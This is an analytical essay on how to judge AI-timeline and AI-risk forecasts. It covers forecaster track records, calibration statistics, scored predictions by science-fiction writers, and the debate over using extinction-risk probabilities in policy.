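In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%. He agrees that forecasters should have moved their dates earlier but asks why they needed METR to do it, when AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He also thinks a forecast should not be so sensitive to a few points on Anthropic's index.

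Frequent revision is a bad sign if the dates always move the same way, because readers can then predict the next change and the forecaster should already have made it. But the AI Futures Project's dates moved later, then earlier. Its model also made a testable claim by giving 1.7 a probability of under 4%, which is how the group discovered that something was wrong with the model.

But the model puts much weaker limits on the date. Changing the shape of one curve moved the forecast for the automated coder by five years, and in December corrections to the model moved the dates further than new evidence did. The largest correction lowered the model's estimate of how much AI contributes to research before full automation. If METR is right, AI was already contributing much more in 2026 than the group expected from the corrected model. The December changes fixed real mistakes, so the old model's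 earlier dates may have been closer to the truth partly because its errors offset some other omission.

The milestone will also be hard to recognise. The group roughly defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep. Companies are unlikely to test this, and one that reached the milestone might keep its researchers anyway. The speed-up is easier to measure, but only while companies give outsiders the kind of access METR had.

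## What track record would make a forecast credible

Few readers can judge the inputs to the AI Futures Project's model, and outsiders can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. When a forecast's reasoning is hard to check, people often look at the forecasters' past accuracy instead. A good record is a reason to trust the forecast, but only if the record is long enough to rule out luck and covers similar questions.

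### Six tests

A record deserves weight if it passes these tests:

- The forecasters registered their predictions before anyone knew the results.
- Each question had rules clear enough for two strangers to agree on the answer.
- The record includes every forecast, not a selection.
- The forecasts were more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming no change or continuing the trend.
- The forecasts were calibrated.
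- The forecasts looked as far ahead as the one now in question, and were about the same kind of event.

Leaving out failures can make luck look like skill. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, about one will get all ten right. A journalist who then interviews only that person will hear from someone whose perfect record came from luck.

The comparison with simple rules keeps forecasters from getting credit for easy questions. Muehlhauser gives the example of predicting that the world's population will exceed 5 billion in ten years. Someone could make hundreds of correct forecasts like this without any skill.

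### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges are too narrow and contain the outcome only half the time. The forecaster still has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right, but only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. The table gives the chance of a hit rate of 80% or better, assuming the questions are independent.

| Record | Ranges really hold 80% of the time | 65% of the time | 50% of the time |
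|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 5 | 74% | 43% | 19% |
| At least 16 of 20 | 63% | 12% | 0.6% |
| At least 40 of 50 | 58% | 2% | 0.001% |

A forecaster with calibrated 80% ranges is only about four times as likely to get at least four out of five forecasts right as one whose ranges contain the outcome half the time. With 20 forecasts, the calibrated forecaster is more than 100 times as likely to get at least 16 right. Milder overconfidence takes longer to detect, and 20 forecasts are too few to rule out a forecaster whose ranges contain the outcome 65% of the time. A strict pass mark would also reject many good forecasters, since a calibrated one gets fewer than 16 out of 20 right more than a third of the time.

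Showing that someone can beat a simple rule takes even more questions. If a forecaster is closer to the truth than the continued trend on 60% of questions, a test needs about 150 independent questions to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. By mid-2025, only 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers.

### Many questions, one surprise

The strength of the evidence from the tournament's four AI questions depends on whether their outcomes were independent. AI experts gave the four outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters did, by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, these factors would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. A reader who had trusted both groups equally would then be more than 98% sure that the experts were the better guide to AI test scores.

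But better language models contributed to all four outcomes. If the outcomes were one surprise counted four times, the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the same reader should be between 67% and 80% sure. The right figure is probably between that range and the figure for four independent outcomes, because a model could have done well on one test and badly on another.

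A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information is lost when results tend to go the same way:

effective number of forecasts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty benchmark forecasts for the same December may provide little more evidence about a forecaster's hit rate than three independent ones, because their results may be correlated. If the average correlation between results is 0.3, the effective number of forecasts falls from 20 to about 3. Adding more benchmarks for that December would hardly help, but adding forecasts for other years and subjects would.

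Different forecasts can also depend on the same data. Costa lists three bottlenecks in the evidence behind AI forecasts: few systems have results on several measures at once, the links between successive benchmarks are uncertain, and much of the evidence comes from a few sources. Costa proposes a common ledger of evidence that would show, among other things, which conclusions depend on a single research programme. For example, an error in Anthropic's data would affect several of the methods that pointed to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

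### Records of long-range forecasts

In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He found a few reviews of large collections of old forecasts, considered scoring some himself, and then commissioned a new study from the researchers who had done one of the most transparent reviews. He still learned little, because the old forecasts failed most of the tests above.

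Many forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define "reliable". Others were precise but still hard to check. A forecast from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The reviewers found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

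Past forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, so a 50% hit rate could mean either good calibration or gross overconfidence. Their forecasts seldom allowed comparison with a simple rule, and forecasters often had little reason to try hard because nobody had a definite plan to check the results.

The best evidence on forecasting skill comes from short-range forecasts. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, which produced the first superforecasters, were for one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser therefore thought the project could reveal little about forecasts of ten years or more.

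A small study has since filled part of this gap. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions asked which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would change their borders. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the time horizon lengthened on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage.

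This is some evidence that knowledge can improve forecasts over decades. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance, whereas AI benchmark scores change quickly. They also acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. The record is a weak basis for ranking forecasters because it depends so much on single events. The specialists' lead grew when the forecasts were rescored as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they were rescored as if there had been a nuclear war instead.

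The study also used a check that doesn't require waiting for the results. If an event has a constant yearly probability f, its probability over T years is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

People tend to underestimate how quickly risks add up over time. A yearly risk of 1%, for example, becomes 63.4% over a century. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an event in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it 41% over 25 years, yet some people give nearly the same answer for both periods. Such inconsistency is an immediate reason to doubt a forecast, though consistent answers can still be wrong. The tournament's experts failed an even simpler check when they gave rapid economic growth a higher probability before 2070 than before 2100.

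One person may not be able to build a proper track record of long-range forecasts. Ten-year forecasts made in the same year are all affected by the same unexpected events, and a 40-year career contains only four separate decades. The 2016 survey of AI researchers is one of the few collections of AI forecasts that are already ten years old, and it covers only one decade.

### Three science-fiction writers

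Some people have tried to get around this problem by scoring the predictions of earlier futurists. In 2022, Karnofsky commissioned Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, an attempt he describes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He chose these three because they were famous for their stories, so their fame did not depend on having been right. Arb ignored the fiction and searched 475 files covering about a third of the writers' nonfiction.

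The table shows the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Arb counted a prediction as difficult if it seemed to go beyond existing trends or to be unusually detailed for its time.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ignoring ambiguous | Right, as a share of all | Difficult ones right, ignoring ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
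| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky judged Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and the overall record "fine". In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books, but he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were much easier to make, such as that there would be no time travel.

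Karnofsky accepts that there is no clear standard for a good hit rate and that others could reach a different verdict. Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring rules. His percentages leave out ambiguous predictions and near misses. Someone who counts near misses as misses would use a figure closer to the hit rate across all predictions, which is nine points lower for Asimov. A strict grader would also exclude a statement that something "may well" happen, because no outcome could prove it wrong.

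Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Only six of Asimov's difficult predictions about technology had a definite date and a clear result. He got five of them right, but someone with a 50% chance of getting each one right would do at least that well 11% of the time.

Scores also vary with the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles using Arb's rules. The model found 15 predictions where Arb had found 14. Ten of them matched, and seven of those ten got the same score. This agreement is partly a result of Spicer adjusting the instructions to bring the model's scores, which were generally harsher, closer to Arb's. The number of predictions the model found in the article varied from 12 to 17 between runs, so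 the denominator of any hit rate is uncertain too.

Other futurists' hit rates vary just as widely. Karnofsky cites two reviews of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. His predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false. Of his predictions for 2019, 52% were plainly false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil expected exponential progress in one technology after another, so his record is a warning about extending trends too broadly and too far. But it is only one person's record, and his predictions for 2019 may have been bolder than those for 2009.

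Karnofsky and Muehlhauser also disagree about Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations for the year 2000, about 45% of which came true. Muehlhauser interprets the list as expressing 90–95% confidence and concludes that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that people can make interesting predictions that come true nearly half the time and still be too sure of them. Both can be right, because the list is a poor source of probabilities but may have been a useful guide to what was worth preparing for.

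He argues that forecasts of transformative AI involve far more work than these writers put into their predictions, and would deserve attention even if they were no better than Asimov's or Heinlein's. But a forecast of transformative AI has about an even chance of coming true if it is like one of Asimov's difficult predictions, and about a 6% chance if it is like one of Heinlein's. The writers' records don't show which comparison is right.

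### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record.

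Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because many similar drivers have had accidents. Nothing like human extinction from AI has happened before. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids, although no large one has hit in modern times, because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th percentile of AI experts' estimates was 12%, at least 100 times the 25th percentile of superforecasters' estimates.

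Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a record of past accuracy can't make forecasts of rare events credible, because exaggerating the probability of such events barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million questions under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score.

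Those numbers are large because the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so only about one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough to matter. A test made up only of rare events would work much faster. If someone correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If none does, the estimates were probably too high. Such a test can therefore detect gross exaggeration, though few tournaments have asked hundreds of questions about rare events. Even then, skill at judging the risk of rare floods or bank failures may not carry over to AI.

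They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The log score penalizes very low forecasts so heavily when the event happens that an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of their range. They explain more precisely in a footnote that proper scoring rules reward people for stating the mean of their range, which can be much higher than the median. But the mean is the right answer. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should put the overall probability at about 0.5%, because a bet at those odds would be fair.

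The advice to trust superforecasters more than AI experts, if either, looks weaker than it did in 2024. It relied on earlier research in which specialists did worse, but the tournament's experts later proved more accurate on the AI questions. This doesn't support the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk, because short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of that risk. The published medians may also influence future forecasters. If a later tournament again pays people to predict each other's answers, the estimates could move closer together without any new evidence.

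Narayanan and Kapoor think AI milestones such as benchmarks are easier to forecast, and that skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. They worry instead about what the milestones mean. They agreed with Metaculus forecasters who gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition was too weak to matter much for policy.

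### Declining to forecast

One reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how the two of them can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk.

A government that refuses to state a probability still has to decide what to do. Suppose it compares the cost of a policy with the loss that the policy is expected to prevent. The policy is then worth adopting if:

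probability of the disaster × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost of the policy

A policy that costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of losing 1,000 units is worthwhile if the risk without it is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.2% or the policy would less than halve it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this way of deciding. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they compare arguments based on tiny probabilities of enormous losses to Pascal's wager. Their objection is a serious reason to demand more evidence for coercive policies than for research or monitoring. It doesn't justify a low estimate of the risk, because the principle would be the same if the true probability were 20%.

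They do not always separate the two issues. They list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They leave out reasons for underestimating it because, they argue, those who want restrictions must justify their numbers. That rule is defensible in a policy debate, but it biases an estimate of the risk, since someone who looks only for reasons the estimate is too high can only lower it.

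### Unequal costs

People who want governments to prepare often argue that being unprepared for powerful AI would do far more harm than preparing too early. In the formula above, a larger possible loss lowers the probability needed to justify a policy, but it doesn't change the probability itself. A homeowner can sensibly buy fire insurance while believing that the house will almost certainly not burn down.

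Raising a probability estimate because the stakes are high counts the stakes twice. If the probability is 2% and the loss is 1,000 units, the expected loss is 20. A cautious adviser who reports 10% "to be safe" raises the expected loss to 100, although the severity was already included in the 1,000 units. Reporting a lower probability because restrictions are expensive would be the same mistake in the other direction.

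The formula also shows that a disagreement between forecasters matters when the threshold for adopting a policy lies between their estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Either estimate would justify a policy that is worthwhile above 0.2%, but only the experts' would justify one that is worthwhile only above 1%. A government considering the second policy would need to know which group to believe, so a better record of accuracy is most valuable in such cases.

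Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners use, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They recommend that agencies make adjustable plans and set triggers for reconsidering them, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself. The comparison works best for cheap preparations. Planners with limited budgets still have to choose between scenarios, and to do that they need some view of which are more likely.

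We also can't tell from a probability of disaster what a policy would change. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a predicted date would change with the level of investment. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this would be especially hard for AI, because companies already work to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. It is unclear what "no safety measures" would mean, and so what to measure a policy's effect against.

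### Transformationalists and sceptics

The burden of proof also depends on what someone claims. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will. They argue that the camps differ mainly over three non-technical questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and how technology develops in the long run.

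They also distinguish strong from weak versions of each position. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable. Nick Bostrom holds the weaker view that it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. If each condition has an 80% chance and the two are independent, there is a 64% chance that both hold. Someone who claims the change is inevitable would have to be practically certain of both.

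Fisher and Severini conclude that the strong position carries a heavy burden of argument, and a failed forecast by the historian Henry Adams supports them. In the early 1900s, Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, generalised this into a law of accelerating progress, and predicted that the curve would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. AI has advanced quickly, but progress has not become infinite. Adams applied his law to all technology, so it gave him no way to tell which trends would last.

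The burden of proof is lighter for someone who merely gives transformative AI a substantial probability, but confident sceptics have a burden too. Davidson's prior gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. Lowering that to 1% requires evidence that is almost nine times as likely if AGI won't arrive by then as if it will. A sceptic could instead start from a lower prior, but would have to argue for it.

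Fisher and Severini are right that knowing how to build today's systems doesn't make someone an authority on the long-run path of technology, and they want a broader range of experts in the debate. But their third question is partly empirical. People with different views of technological progress can make different predictions about test scores or task lengths two years ahead, and the results can then support one view over the other. When both sides predict the same scores, as respondents with different dates for human-level AI largely did in 2025, the results don't help resolve the disagreement.

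Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Fisher and Severini note that believing in a coming transformation gives companies and governments a reason to race for it. A forecast that AGI will arrive early may attract money that brings it closer, making the forecaster look more perceptive than the original evidence justified. Conversely, a prediction of disaster that persuades people to prevent it will count as a false alarm in the forecaster's record.
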